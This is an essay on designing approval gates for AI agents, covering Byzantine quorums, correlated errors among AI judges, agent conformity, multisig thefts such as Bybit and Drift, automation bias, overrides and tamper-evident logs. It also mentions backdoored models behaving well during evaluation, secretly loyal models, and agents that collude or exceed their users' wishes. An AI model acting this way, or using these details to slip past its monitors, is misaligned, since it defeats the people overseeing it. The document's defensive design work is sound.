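An AI model can approve an agent's action in seconds at any hour, while a person may take minutes, so some researchers propose that models do the approving. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) describes a system in which several AI modules receive the same input and must agree before the system acts. A corrupted module could vote for a harmful action, but the action would go ahead only if enough of the others agreed.

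### Agreement with a faulty member

Byzantine agreement is the problem of getting several computers to agree on one decision when some may send false or contradictory messages. Suppose there are n computers, f of them are faulty, and a decision needs q votes. The other computers must be able to reach a decision even if the faulty ones send nothing, so q can be at most n − f.

The members must also never reach two conflicting decisions. Two groups of q members fill 2q places from n members, so they share at least 2q − n members. If that overlap is f or smaller, every shared member might be faulty and vote differently in each group. So 2q − n must exceed f, which guarantees that the groups share an honest member, who votes only once. Setting q to its maximum of n − f gives n − 2f > f, so n must be at least 3f + 1.

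| Members (n) | Faulty (f) | Votes needed (q) | Smallest overlap (2q − n) | Overlap exceeds f? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | No |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | No |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 3 | Yes |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 3 | Yes |

deVadoss and Artzt suggest that a system of five modules might act once three or four sign off. By this calculation three is too few, because two groups of three might have only the faulty module in common.

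Simple approval needs only 2f + 1 members to tolerate f faulty ones, because a trusted gate sends everyone the same fixed request and counts the answers. A faulty member can then only approve or refuse. Without a trusted gate, it can also send different answers to different members. Suppose three modules must set the size of a shop's refund, and two votes are enough. One honest module votes for $50 and the other for $500. The faulty module sends each of them a matching vote, so each counts two votes for its own amount and the shop pays both refunds. With four modules and three votes required, each amount would need two honest votes as well as the faulty one. There are only three honest modules, so both amounts cannot pass.

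A company that trusts its gateway can therefore use a 2-of-3 gate. The larger group is useful if an attacker might take over the gateway itself, because several machines must then count the votes. But tolerating one faulty module requires running four, and the rounds of messages add delay.

Language models are also hard to use in such a group. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that the classical protocols assume members behave predictably, but two honest models can answer the same question differently. Limiting the answers to a few fixed choices, such as approve or refuse, makes them easier to compare.

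Even when AI models are the approvers, ordinary software should run the approval protocol. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), language models exchanged messages to agree on a number, and their success rate collapsed when just one agent was faulty. Larger groups did worse even when no agent was faulty.

### How often models make the same mistake

The Byzantine calculation allows for f faulty members, but if every model makes the same mistake, all n members are faulty. Models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In a larger set of 349 models, sharing a developer raised this agreement by about 7 percentage points and sharing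 a basic architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different developers. The study did not isolate the effect of shared training data.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) calculates that a panel of n judges is worth n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges, where r is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, no panel could be worth more than 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

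Rewording the prompt or reversing the order of the options hardly changed the result, so a company gains little independence by giving the same models different instructions. Human panels were worth about twice as many independent votes as panels of models on the same questions. These questions asked whether one sentence followed from another, and human annotators often disagreed about the answers, so the figures may not carry over to code or payments.

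Correlation alone doesn't determine how often two approvers fail together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two models that wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂:

Chance that both accept = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each wrongly accept 10% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.36, the average that Gorbett and colleagues found within model families in one set of tests, this rises to 4.2%. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation to 0.26, which reduces the rate to 3.3%. Halving each model's error rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would reduce it to 2%, so improving accuracy can help more than using different model families.

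Gorbett and colleagues' measurements were even less encouraging. They used two kinds of classifier that read a model's internal activity to judge whether a claim is true. Pairing models from different families lowered the rate at which both accepted a false claim from 9.8% to 8.9% with one kind of classifier, but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with the other.

Testing models in pairs can also understate how often a whole panel fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems (5.2%), while a statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted 2.1%. The beta-factor model describes this kind of common cause, and adding another model to the panel would probably not remove it.

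A company can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues suggest asking about opposite claims separately, for instance whether one number is larger than another and then whether it is smaller. If two models accept both claims, they must share a mistake. The test misses models that consistently give the same wrong answer.

### What discussion does to a vote

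Approvers who confer can pool what they know, but they can also talk one another out of a correct objection. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 models the same wrong answer from seven peers. The models adopted it over their own judgement 13.3% of the time, or 6.7% when they reasoned step by step first. The rate without reasoning rose to 16.7% when the peers belonged to the model's own group, even if the group was defined only by an arbitrary colour.

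Letting agents read one another's assessments before voting can do much more damage when there is something conspicuous for them to agree on. *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) asked the agents in a failed system to identify the component at fault. One test used a simulated trading system with twelve agents and a harmless oddity in its data. Agents that voted privately usually named the real culprit. When they read one another's assessments first, many added the agent associated with the oddity to their accusations, and accuracy fell by 49 percentage points for two of the three models tested. In the other two sets of tests, sharing assessments made little difference to accuracy, although unanimous votes became more common.

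Discussion can still correct a group that starts out wrong if members voice their doubts. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this with a threshold. A correct minority can win over the group only if *c* is below γ / (γ + *a*), where *c* is the share of disagreements with the majority that agents hide, *a* is the rate at which agents that hide a disagreement then adopt the majority's answer as their own, and γ is the net rate at which open dissent corrects mistakes. If γ is 0.2 and *a* is 0.3, the minority can succeed only if agents hide fewer than 40% of their disagreements.

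A unanimous vote after a discussion may conceal disagreement. *Silent Dissent* (2026) found that agents that had abandoned a correct answer to join the majority still represented the premise behind that answer in their internal activity.

### Blind votes, assigned dissent and different developers

Blind voting, in which each model commits to an answer before seeing the others' answers, has the strongest support of the three remedies. In Dellibarda Varela and colleagues' tests, agents that first assessed the failure on their own and then voted privately beat a single outside model in all nine combinations of model and task. In the trading system, the best-performing model's accuracy rose from 54% to 85%. The models had to process 5 to 23 times as much text in the cases where the researchers measured it. Blind voting doesn't help if every model starts with the same misconception.

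The evidence for assigned dissent, where one member's job is to object, is less direct. Mansuri and colleagues told every agent to answer honestly, rather than appointing one objector, and found that agents hid fewer disagreements and gained more from discussion. But Soffer and colleagues found that a single correct ally did not reliably help a model resist a wrong majority. When the majority came from the model's own group and the ally from another, conformity rose to 21.4%. So an assigned objector should be able to suspend the request and call in a person without having to persuade the other models.

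In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, using models from different developers did little to reduce shared errors. Chen found that a varied group of models beat repeated answers from one model when the models were equally good. The strongest evidence for mixing developers comes from code review.

### AI reviewers and malicious code

*CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents plant 1,088 exploitable flaws in changes to widely used open-source software, and three AI reviewers tried to find and repair them. The reviewers caught 85%, 88% and 91% of the flaws. A reviewer from a different developer caught about two-thirds of the flaws that a Claude reviewer missed.

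Only 28 flaws got past all three reviewers, but one or two would be expected if the reviewers' misses had been independent. The number was higher because some flaws were harder for every reviewer to find.

The catch rates may understate how well the reviewers would do as approvers, because Yang and colleagues counted a rejected change as a miss if the reviewer repaired the wrong code. Most of the misses by GPT-6-Sol, the best of the three reviewers, were of this kind. A gate that blocked every rejected change would have stopped those attacks, even though the reviewer had misunderstood the problem.

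Other tests found lower detection rates. *PRWeaver* (Wang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) found that AI reviewers detected 50% to 60% of attacks when they examined each proposed change separately. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight leading models on 265 real changes that had accidentally introduced vulnerabilities, and the models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of them. The studies used different software and scoring, so a company should test a reviewer on its own code before relying on any of these rates.

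A reviewer that rejected everything would catch every attack, so catch rates need to be read alongside false alarm rates. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) evaluates a tool that looks for backdoors in code changes. To limit false alarms, the tool reports only behaviour that is both new to the program and unusual for that kind of software.

In *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, Ge (2026) tested models on the related task of judging whether an agent's proposed actions matched its instructions. Two judges working in sequence stopped about 92% of malicious actions and wrongly blocked 1.9% to 6.7% of harmless ones. The attackers did not adapt to the judges, so real attackers might do better.

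Because most actions are harmless, even these low rates can produce more false alarms than real ones. If 100 of 10,000 actions are malicious, the judges stop 92 of them and raise between 188 and 663 false alarms, so only 12% to 33% of alarms are real. If just one action in 10,000 is malicious, even the lower rate produces about 190 false alarms for each attack. At three minutes each, checking them would take a person nine and a half hours.

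### One compromise that reaches every vote

Byzantine agreement protects against up to f faulty members, however they fail, but it can't stop one attack from corrupting more than f of them. Suppose four modules each have an independent 1% chance of compromise, and a harmful action needs three votes. An attacker then has about a 1 in 250,000 chance of controlling at least three modules. If one administrator's account can change all four modules' prompts, and that account has a 1% chance of compromise, the attacker's chance rises to at least 1 in 100.

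If four models from different developers all send their votes through one software library, a poisoned release of that library could turn each refusal into an approval. If the approvers are copies of one model, replacing the approved weights file corrupts every copy the next time it loads. A backdoor planted during training would already be in all of them.

The Space Shuttle's designers faced a similar problem, as deVadoss and Artzt describe. Four of the shuttle's computers ran the same software and could outvote one that disagreed, but a bug in that software could have affected all four. A fifth computer therefore ran independently written software as a backup.

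For AI approvers, this separation has to cover administration as well as design. Different teams should control the modules' prompts and credentials, and each module should sign its vote on its own machine, so that shared software can't alter it unnoticed. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, uses the term "singular governance" for systems in which one organisation can reach every agent. This makes the agents easy to shut down, but it also means that a senior administrator may be able to control every vote. A company that wants to rule this out may need an outside organisation to run one of the approvers.

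### Governance inside the model or in a separate layer

A developer can train a model to refuse harmful actions, or have the agents doing a task watch one another. It can instead put decisions about whether to allow an action in a separate layer that the model doing the task can't change.

One argument for governance inside the system is that the agents already know what they were trying to do, while an outside judge has to reconstruct this from a log that may be too long for it to process reliably. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues' results support this argument, since the agents' private votes did better than the outside judge at diagnosing faults. However, the agents voted after the work had finished, and nobody was trying to manipulate their votes. A second argument is that training protects a model wherever it runs, including places where nobody has installed a gate.

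Sawaf (2026), in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, argues that a system can't govern itself any more than a football team can referee its own match. Sawaf proposes a judging layer that is connected to the running AI but sits outside it, and whose decisions outside authorities can inspect. Adding a second model would not satisfy Sawaf if the developer controlled both. The argument relies heavily on the definition of "governance" and doesn't show that an outside judge would catch more attacks. It is stronger on conflicts of interest, since a developer under commercial pressure could weaken a layer it controls.

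*Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proposes using fixed software, rather than an AI model, to approve commands. The software checks each command against signed rules, much as a reference monitor controls access to files, and replaces forbidden commands with safe ones. Text that misleads a language model can't make this software skip a rule. The paper includes a formal proof of security, but it assumes that people can write adequate rules and that attackers don't tamper with the hardware.

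Unlike fixed rules, a judging model can assess whether an action makes sense, but the text it reads may contain an attacker's instructions. It is therefore sensible to enforce limits, such as the size of a payment, with fixed rules that the judging model cannot override, and to let the model refuse actions the rules would allow. The working model's own training reduces the number of bad requests that reach either check. In Ge's tests, a complete system with a judging model took about one second per action, which is fast enough for a refund but too slow for some machinery.

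### Agents that approve one another

One objection to AI approvers is that agents can approve one another's requests. Alice, who approved her own coding agent's work in an earlier example, could instead set up a review agent to approve it. Approvals from ten more of her agents would make the record look better, but the change would be no safer.

An approval gate should count independent principals rather than agents. A principal here is the person or organisation an agent acts for, whereas in access control the word can mean a single account. This rule extends Simon and Zurko's point that duties have to be separated between people rather than accounts. For each vote, the gate needs a record of who can change the agent's instructions, credentials or model, so that it can count votes the same party can control as one.

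Suppose Alice's change has approvals from Alice, her coding agent, her review agent and an agent run by the security team. Those four approvals come from two principals, Alice and the security team. Since Alice proposed the change, only the security team's approval is independent, and a rule requiring approval from two principals besides the proposer would block the change. If Alice's agent hires another agent to review the change, that agent's approval also counts as hers. If one administrator can rewrite the instructions for both Alice's agents and the security team's agent, all four approvals may depend on that administrator.

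Even agents with separate principals may be too willing to agree. Soffer and colleagues found that models were more likely to follow a mistaken majority when it was labelled as fellow AI systems than when it had no group label. They also cite an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, which reported that the agents involved called themselves "the swarm" and strongly pressured one another to follow group norms. Blind voting reduces this pressure, but agents could still communicate through shared files or code comments.

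For serious actions, a company can avoid much of the problem by letting AI approvers refuse a request but not counting their approvals towards the quorum. An agent that approves everything then adds no protection, but it can't replace a human approval either. However, a compromised agent can hold up work by refusing everything, so people need a way to investigate and overrule a refusal.

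## When several honest approvers approve a malicious request

A quorum can fail even when every approver is honest and each approval is genuine. The clearest examples come from cryptocurrency, where companies often keep large sums in multi-signature wallets. These wallets release funds only after a set number of people each sign the transaction with their own key.

### Bybit: three signatures and one web page

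On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in digital assets from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korean hackers. Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a reprinted New York Times report, says that Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, approved what looked like a routine transfer between two company accounts. Two other executives also had to sign. Half an hour after Zhou signed, the chief financial officer called to tell him the money was gone.

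Bybit's wallet software came from a supplier called Safe, and the signers read each transaction on Safe's web page. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) reported that the attackers had compromised a Safe developer's machine and used it to propose a disguised transaction. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) explain in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* that the attackers altered the page so that it worked normally except when Bybit was about to move money from the targeted wallet. The page then displayed the expected transfer but gave the signers a different transaction to sign, which handed the attackers control of the wallet.

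Zhou was the last to sign. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, he said that every signer had seen the correct destination on the page and that the page's web address was genuine, but that he had not checked the details on his hardware wallet, the small device that holds a signer's key. Checking might not have been enough. Rivas and colleagues found that both the real and false transactions would be hard for a person to read on such devices. Bybit had also intentionally signed a transaction of a similar form that January, so a signer who noticed the unusual format might still have accepted it.

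The single point of compromise was Safe's web page, which an attacker could change through the machine of one developer who didn't work for Bybit. Bybit said that two outside security firms had found no sign of a compromise in its systems. A larger quorum would not have helped if the extra signers had relied on the same page. This is the case described earlier, in which the approvers fail almost entirely for the same reason.

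Reviewing Safe's source code would not have exposed the attack either, because outside researchers found no flaw in it. As at SolarWinds, the attackers changed what users received rather than the code developers reviewed. Rivas and colleagues say that pinning the page's scripts to approved hashes would have worked if the attackers could alter only those scripts, but not if they could also rewrite the page itself.

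Rivas and colleagues also suggest checking each transaction against fixed policies. A rule allowing the wallet to send money only to listed accounts would have blocked the false transaction, however convincing the display was. But the attackers collected the signatures and submitted the transaction themselves, so a check by Bybit just before submission would have come too late. The check would have to happen before the last person signs, or be part of the program that controls the wallet.

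### Drift: two compromised devices and approvals that never expired

Drift Protocol, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, lost about $295 million on 1 April 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* explains that a council of five people held administrative control and that any action needed approval from two of them.

The preliminary account from Drift (2026) describes six months of preparation. People posing as a trading firm met Drift's contributors at conferences in several countries, discussed trading strategies with them and deposited more than $1 million of their own money. They also shared links to software, as real trading firms do. Drift believes the group may have compromised one contributor through a code repository and another through a test version of a wallet app.

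The attackers then got two council members to sign transactions that handed over control of the platform. Solana transactions normally expire after about 90 seconds, but these used a feature that keeps a signed transaction valid indefinitely, so the attackers could collect the signatures and wait. It remains unclear what the signers saw. BlockSec attributes the signatures to phishing or misleading requests, while Nexus Mutual's *Drift Protocol* reports that the attackers obtained them through the compromised devices. In June, Drift (2026) reported that the security company Mandiant had attributed the attack to a North Korean group.

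In both the Bybit and Drift thefts, honest people signed something they didn't understand. But Bybit's signers all depended on one supplier's page, while Drift's attackers appear to have compromised two contributors separately, which was enough because Drift required only two approvals. Requiring three of the five signers to approve would have forced the attackers to deceive another person, although a group willing to spend six months on the attack might have managed that too.

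Drift's *Recovery Plan for Affected Users* (2026) removes the feature that kept signatures valid indefinitely and adds a compulsory delay, with alerts, between approval and execution. During the delay, someone who never saw the misleading request can notice the pending change and stop it, so the remedies don't rely only on better-informed signers.

### Shared code beneath the approvals

Some thefts from systems with divided keys don't involve deceiving anyone. In November 2026, thieves took about $12.6 million from Chainflip, a service that exchanges cryptocurrencies. Its validators, the computers that jointly authorise transactions, each held a piece of the signing keys. According to Onchain Diary's *Chainflip*, the company found that a flaw in a networking library let an attacker run code on the validators and copy the pieces. The attacker could then sign transactions without asking the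 validators to approve them.

THORChain, another cryptocurrency exchange network, lost about $10 million through a combination of three minor flaws in its validators' signing code. Vaults that used a different signature scheme were not exposed, which is evidence for varying the software behind a quorum as well as the people.

The Binance theft described earlier also seems to have involved bypassing approvers rather than deceiving them. According to Onchain Diary's *Binance Hack*, the attackers found a token for deploying software and used it to push the transactions through. More careful review would not have helped if no request reached the approvers.

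Chainflip's monitoring raised a warning eight minutes after the first theft, but nobody acted on it for 52 minutes. The monitor was still being trialled and had a history of false alarms. But faster attention alone might not have saved much. Once a team member raised the alarm, replacing the Ethereum vault's key took another 72 minutes. At that speed, a replacement started at the first warning would still have finished about 50 minutes after the thieves emptied that vault.

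### How often people accept requests

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, call it approval fatigue when an agent asks permission so often that its user clicks "approve" by reflex. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts.

To tell whether people are paying attention, a company needs to know how often they accept requests they should refuse, and that figure doesn't measure this. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect approver would accept 99.9% of all requests. Users may also refuse a harmless request because they would prefer a different approach.

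Anthropic's February 2026 study of how people use agents found that new Claude Code users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some of them had apparently moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong. This can be a sensible way to supervise code on a test machine, but interrupting an agent after a payment has gone through won't stop the payment.

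Controlled experiments give clearer evidence of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of checking other information. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer that alerted them to most problems. They missed 41% of the problems it did not flag, while students without it missed 3% of the same problems. When the computer recommended a wrong action, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though reliable instruments contradicted it.

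The participants were students in a simulation, so professionals might do better. The second result is still worrying for approval gates, because an agent's request is also a recommendation. An approver who reads the agent's confident explanation may not open a file that contradicts it.

People also miss things more often when those things are rare. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search cluttered images for tools, a task loosely modelled on screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Probably far less than 1% of requests at most companies are malicious. An approver who has seen thousands of harmless requests has a similar reason to expect the next one to be harmless, although reading a request is not the same as searching an image.

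### Whether a second approver makes the first less careful

After the Drift theft, Michael Pearl of the security company Cyvers argued that multi-signature wallets can create a false sense of security because spreading responsibility across signers reduces scrutiny. This is his opinion, reported in index.vn's *North Korea-linked group carried out a six-month operation*, and not a measurement. Some experimental evidence supports the idea, but little of it comes from approval gates.

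In the best-known experiment, from 1968, John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom with someone who then appeared to have a seizure. Of the students who believed they were the only listener, 85% sought help before the seizure ended. This fell to 62% when they thought one other person was listening, and 31% when they thought four others were. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. The effect may be smaller for approvers because, unlike bystanders, they have a defined duty.

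In a more relevant 2023 study, Dietlind Helene Cymek, Anna Truckenbrodt and Linda Onnasch asked 42 people to inspect images of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and half checked boards that a robot had already inspected. The robot missed five defects late in the task. People working alone found 4.2 of those five on average, and people working after the robot found 3.3. The second group therefore missed about twice as many, although they spent a similar amount of time looking. An engineer who approves a change after an AI reviewer has passed it is in much the same position.

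Other evidence is less discouraging. In 2000, Skitka and colleagues compared two-person crews with individuals in their flight simulation and found that both were about equally likely to make mistakes. In breast cancer screening, however, Paul Taylor and Henry Potts combined the results of many studies in 2008 and found that two readers of each mammogram, with a procedure for settling disagreements, detected more cancers than one and recalled fewer healthy women for further tests.

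Two people are more useful when each has to reach a separate judgement. A flight crew that shares one display and one task can easily defer to the computer together. An approval system should use blind voting for people as well as for AI models, and record each person's decision under their name. It should also not tell reviewers that an AI has already found nothing wrong.

### A separate display of the true request

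Multi-party approval doesn't help if careful approvers all see a false version of the request. Each approver needs a way to read the actual request without relying on the system that submitted it. Rivas and colleagues say that a hardware wallet with a readable display can protect a signer even when an attacker fully controls the signer's laptop. Drift decided to require dedicated signing devices and independent verification of each transaction outside the main signing interface.

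For an AI agent, the gate could send the exact action to an app on the approver's phone, without passing it through the agent or the agent's computer. The phone would sign a hash of the action it displayed, and the gate would carry out only an action with that hash. An attacker who altered the approver's laptop screen would have to compromise the phone too.

The second device can also become a shared weakness. White's *At least $86 million stolen via tampered Ledger hardware wallets* describes thefts of $86 million to $93 million from more than 300 Ledger wallets. The manufacturer said the wallets appeared to have come from one reseller, and at least one contained an unauthorised implant. If three approvers order their devices together from such a reseller, the quorum again depends on one supplier. Buying from different sources reduces this risk but makes the devices harder to manage.

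An accurate display does little to help an approver who can't understand it. Bybit's signers needed a plain statement, rather than a line of code, telling them that the transaction would replace the program controlling the wallet. As with the gate's preview described earlier, the summary should not come from the requester. A separate program can produce it by running the action on a copy of the system and reporting what changes.

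Fixed software is harder to mislead than a language model when summarising requests, just as it is when approving them. It can report the most important facts, such as the destination of a payment or the number of files an agent would delete. The main evidence for independent summaries is that they could have exposed attacks like the one on Bybit. There is much less evidence from trials with real approvers. A poor summary might do harm if people stop reading the request itself.

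### Fewer requests, and a reason for each approval

Narasimha sorts an agent's actions by risk, so fewer of them reach a person. Huang and Zhou suggest a similar scheme that also considers whether an action is reversible. They don't measure whether this makes approvers more careful, but it gives approvers more time for each decision.

Anthropic reported in 2025 that sandboxing Claude Code cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. Suppose an engineer spends ten minutes a day on 100 prompts, or six seconds each. With 84% fewer prompts, the same ten minutes would allow about 37 seconds each. But the engineer might spend less time on approvals instead, so a company should check whether engineers catch more malicious requests as well as whether they get fewer prompts.

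Companies can also replace some approval prompts with an automatic judge. Anthropic tested one for Claude Code on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the judge missed 17% of them. That may be better than a tired user clicking through prompts, but it is too high for an action like deleting a production database, which a person should still review.

Requiring a written reason is another way to interrupt reflexive approval. There is little evidence for this exact measure, but related experiments support it. In another 2000 study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested ways to make people think before accepting an AI's advice, such as asking them to make their own decision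 first. Among 199 participants, these methods reduced overreliance compared with showing an explanation, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

When approvers must give their reasons in a free-text box, they soon write only "looks fine". A better form requires a fact that the approver can learn only by checking, such as which record confirms that a customer is owed a refund. The approver should find that record independently, because a dishonest requester could otherwise supply the answer. People dislike the extra work, so a company should reserve it for actions that would be hard to reverse. A written reason also doesn't protect against a false display, since Bybit's signers could all have written a sensible explanation of the transfer they saw.

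### Planted requests that measure attention

A company can measure how often approvers miss bad requests by planting some. Similarly, airport X-ray machines occasionally add an image of a weapon to a picture of a harmless bag, then display a notice that it was a test. At an AI company, a planted request might be to send customer records to an unfamiliar address. The gate must always block the planted action, even if everyone approves it.

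Suppose a company thinks an approver misses about 30% of bad requests and wants to estimate the true rate to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. If p is the expected miss rate and d is the margin of error, the number of tests needed is approximately:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

If p is 0.3 and the margin d is 0.1, the estimate requires 81 tests. Halving the margin to 0.05 raises the number to 323. If the approver handles 20 requests a day and one of them is a test, 81 tests take 81 working days, or about four months. A team of five could complete them in just over three weeks, but that would measure the team's average and could hide one careless member.

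Checking whether an excellent approver meets a standard takes fewer tests. If someone missed 10% of bad requests, their chance of catching 29 in a row would be 0.9^29, or 4.7%. A perfect score on 29 tests is therefore good evidence that the miss rate is below 10%. Showing that it is below 1% would take 299 tests without a miss, which is impractical with most people's workloads.

The company can also send the same tests to two approvers to check whether they make the same mistakes. If each misses 30% of 81 tests, they should have about seven joint misses if their errors are independent and about 24 if they always miss the same tests. Fifteen or more joint misses would be strong evidence of a shared weakness, because independent errors would have less than a 1% chance of producing that many. To test for deception of the kind used against Bybit, the company should plant some requests that show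 a harmless action on the main screen and the harmful one on the separate device.

Planted tests may also improve attention by making bad requests less rare. In 2007 experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that short periods with many targets and immediate feedback helped people keep detecting targets when those targets became rare again. But feedback from occasional tests may teach little. A 2025 study of about 19,500 employees at UC San Diego Health, led by Grant Ho, found that phishing training reduced the rate at which employees fell for simulated phishing emails by only 1.7%.

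As with the samples planted to test data filters, the results apply only to attacks that resemble the tests, and approvers shouldn't know what to expect. The gate should also record which requests are tests before anyone sees them, so an insider caught submitting a malicious request can't claim it was a test.

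## People who can override or rewrite the gate

Planted requests test how well approvers apply a gate's rules, but somebody must also be able to change those rules. Every gate has an administrator who sets it up and an owner, usually a company whose executives can dismiss everyone else involved. Most gates also have an emergency override. The administrator, the owner or anyone who can use the override can reduce the number of approvals needed from three to one.

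### Changing the rules

Suppose an online shop requires three of five managers to approve any payment above $1 million, but lets two of them change the gate's rules. An attacker who controls two managers can't send such a payment directly, but can lower the requirement to two approvals and then send it. Changing the rules should therefore take at least as many approvals as the most protected action they cover. A compulsory delay with alerts, like the one Drift adopted, would give the honest managers time to object.

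The list of approvers needs the same protection, because an administrator who can add accounts can create accounts for three fake managers. The people who run the login system pose an equal risk. When a manager loses a hardware key, someone has to register a new one, and a person who can do that alone could register keys in several managers' names and cast their votes.

The gate relies on a database that stores its rules and a cloud account that runs it. Anyone who can change either one can bypass the approval process. A company should list every way to change the gate and find the smallest group of people who could do it. If one database administrator could do it alone, the gate's effective quorum is one, even if it is configured to require more approvers.

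### Emergency overrides

Suppose a faulty update takes the shop offline at 3 a.m., when only one engineer is awake. An override lets her install a repair without a second approval. If her account always has this power, anyone who steals it can use the override too. The standard safeguard is to make each override expire, alert other people and leave a record that she can't edit.

An intruder can still do damage before an override expires. If the security team takes 20 minutes to respond to the alert, the intruder has 20 minutes to send payments or copy data. The company should therefore also limit what the override allows. It can reasonably let the engineer restore an earlier approved version in an emergency, but it should not let her copy model weights, change the gate's rules or switch off the log. The alert should go to people outside her team, and one of them should check afterwards what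 she did.

A team that uses its override every day will stop investigating each use, so a malicious use can pass unnoticed. Frequent use often means the ordinary gate has too few available approvers. In that case, adding a spare approver is better than relying on the override.

### How a tamper-evident log works

An administrator who misuses an override will probably want to erase the record. A tamper-evident log, like the agent log described earlier, makes this harder because each entry contains a hash of the one before it. If entry 500 records the override and the administrator edits it, its hash will no longer match the hash stored in entry 501.

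The administrator could then recalculate entry 501 and every later entry, which would take a computer well under a second. The chain therefore gives little protection against someone who controls the whole log, unless another party holds a copy of the latest hash. If the system sends the latest hash to an outside organisation every hour, that organisation can later check that the log still produces it. The administrator can't feasibly construct a different history with the same hash.

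Many logs arrange their hashes in a tree. The software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash covers the whole log. An auditor can then confirm that one entry belongs to a log of a million by checking about 20 hashes, because 2^20 is just over a million. An administrator might still show one history to the auditor and another to the board, but the auditor and the board can expose this by comparing the hashes they received.

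All of this detects tampering only after it has happened. If someone copies the weights, the log may prove it an hour later, but by then they have been stolen. The administrator can also rewrite anything recorded since the last hash went out. Checking the log can't reveal an action that was never recorded, so the company should compare the log with records that someone else keeps, such as a payment provider's list of transfers.

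For new models, Banerjee and Aarne recommend logging who approved the deployment, what testing took place and how the model should behave. An investigator can later compare the model's actual behaviour with the logged description.

### Executives as insiders

An employee who finds a suspicious entry in the log will usually report it to a manager, which doesn't help if the manager or the manager's boss is responsible. Banerjee and Aarne count executives as insiders and argue that companies constrain them less than other staff. Senior leaders can often override security controls, and they can present unusual access as a business need. A chief executive who asked for a full copy of the weights for an important partner might not face the questions an engineer would. Leaders may also influence the reviews that are supposed to check them, since they decide the reviewers' pay and promotion.

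Banerjee and Aarne expect the temptation to take secret control of an AI system to be greatest when a company suddenly gains a much more capable one. An executive who secretly controlled it could automate campaigns to influence policy, or deploy agents that served the executive's own interests. They cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen as evidence that concentrated power without accountability is dangerous.

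The closest comparison is Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them, much as a backdoored model can behave well during evaluation. Several managers and engineers took part, so requiring a second signature would not have stopped them. Outside researchers found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road.

A company can take away its executives' technical permissions, because a chief executive has no need to edit a system prompt personally. An executive who wants a change must then ask someone else to make it, and that person can refuse. Banerjee and Aarne warn that junior researchers are also a risk, because they work directly on data and weights and attract less attention than executives. An executive planning sabotage would probably need a junior researcher's help.

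### Secret loyalties

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. The actor might be a hostile state or an executive at the company that made the model. An executive who planted such a loyalty would not need to override any gate later, because the approved model would already advance their interests.

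The paper cites xAI's Grok 4, a deployed model that systematically consulted Elon Musk's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. In July 2025, users noticed it searching for Musk's posts before giving its opinion on controversial subjects. xAI said this was unintended. By its account, the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own but was built by xAI, so it looked up what the company or Musk had said. xAI then changed the system prompt to discourage this.

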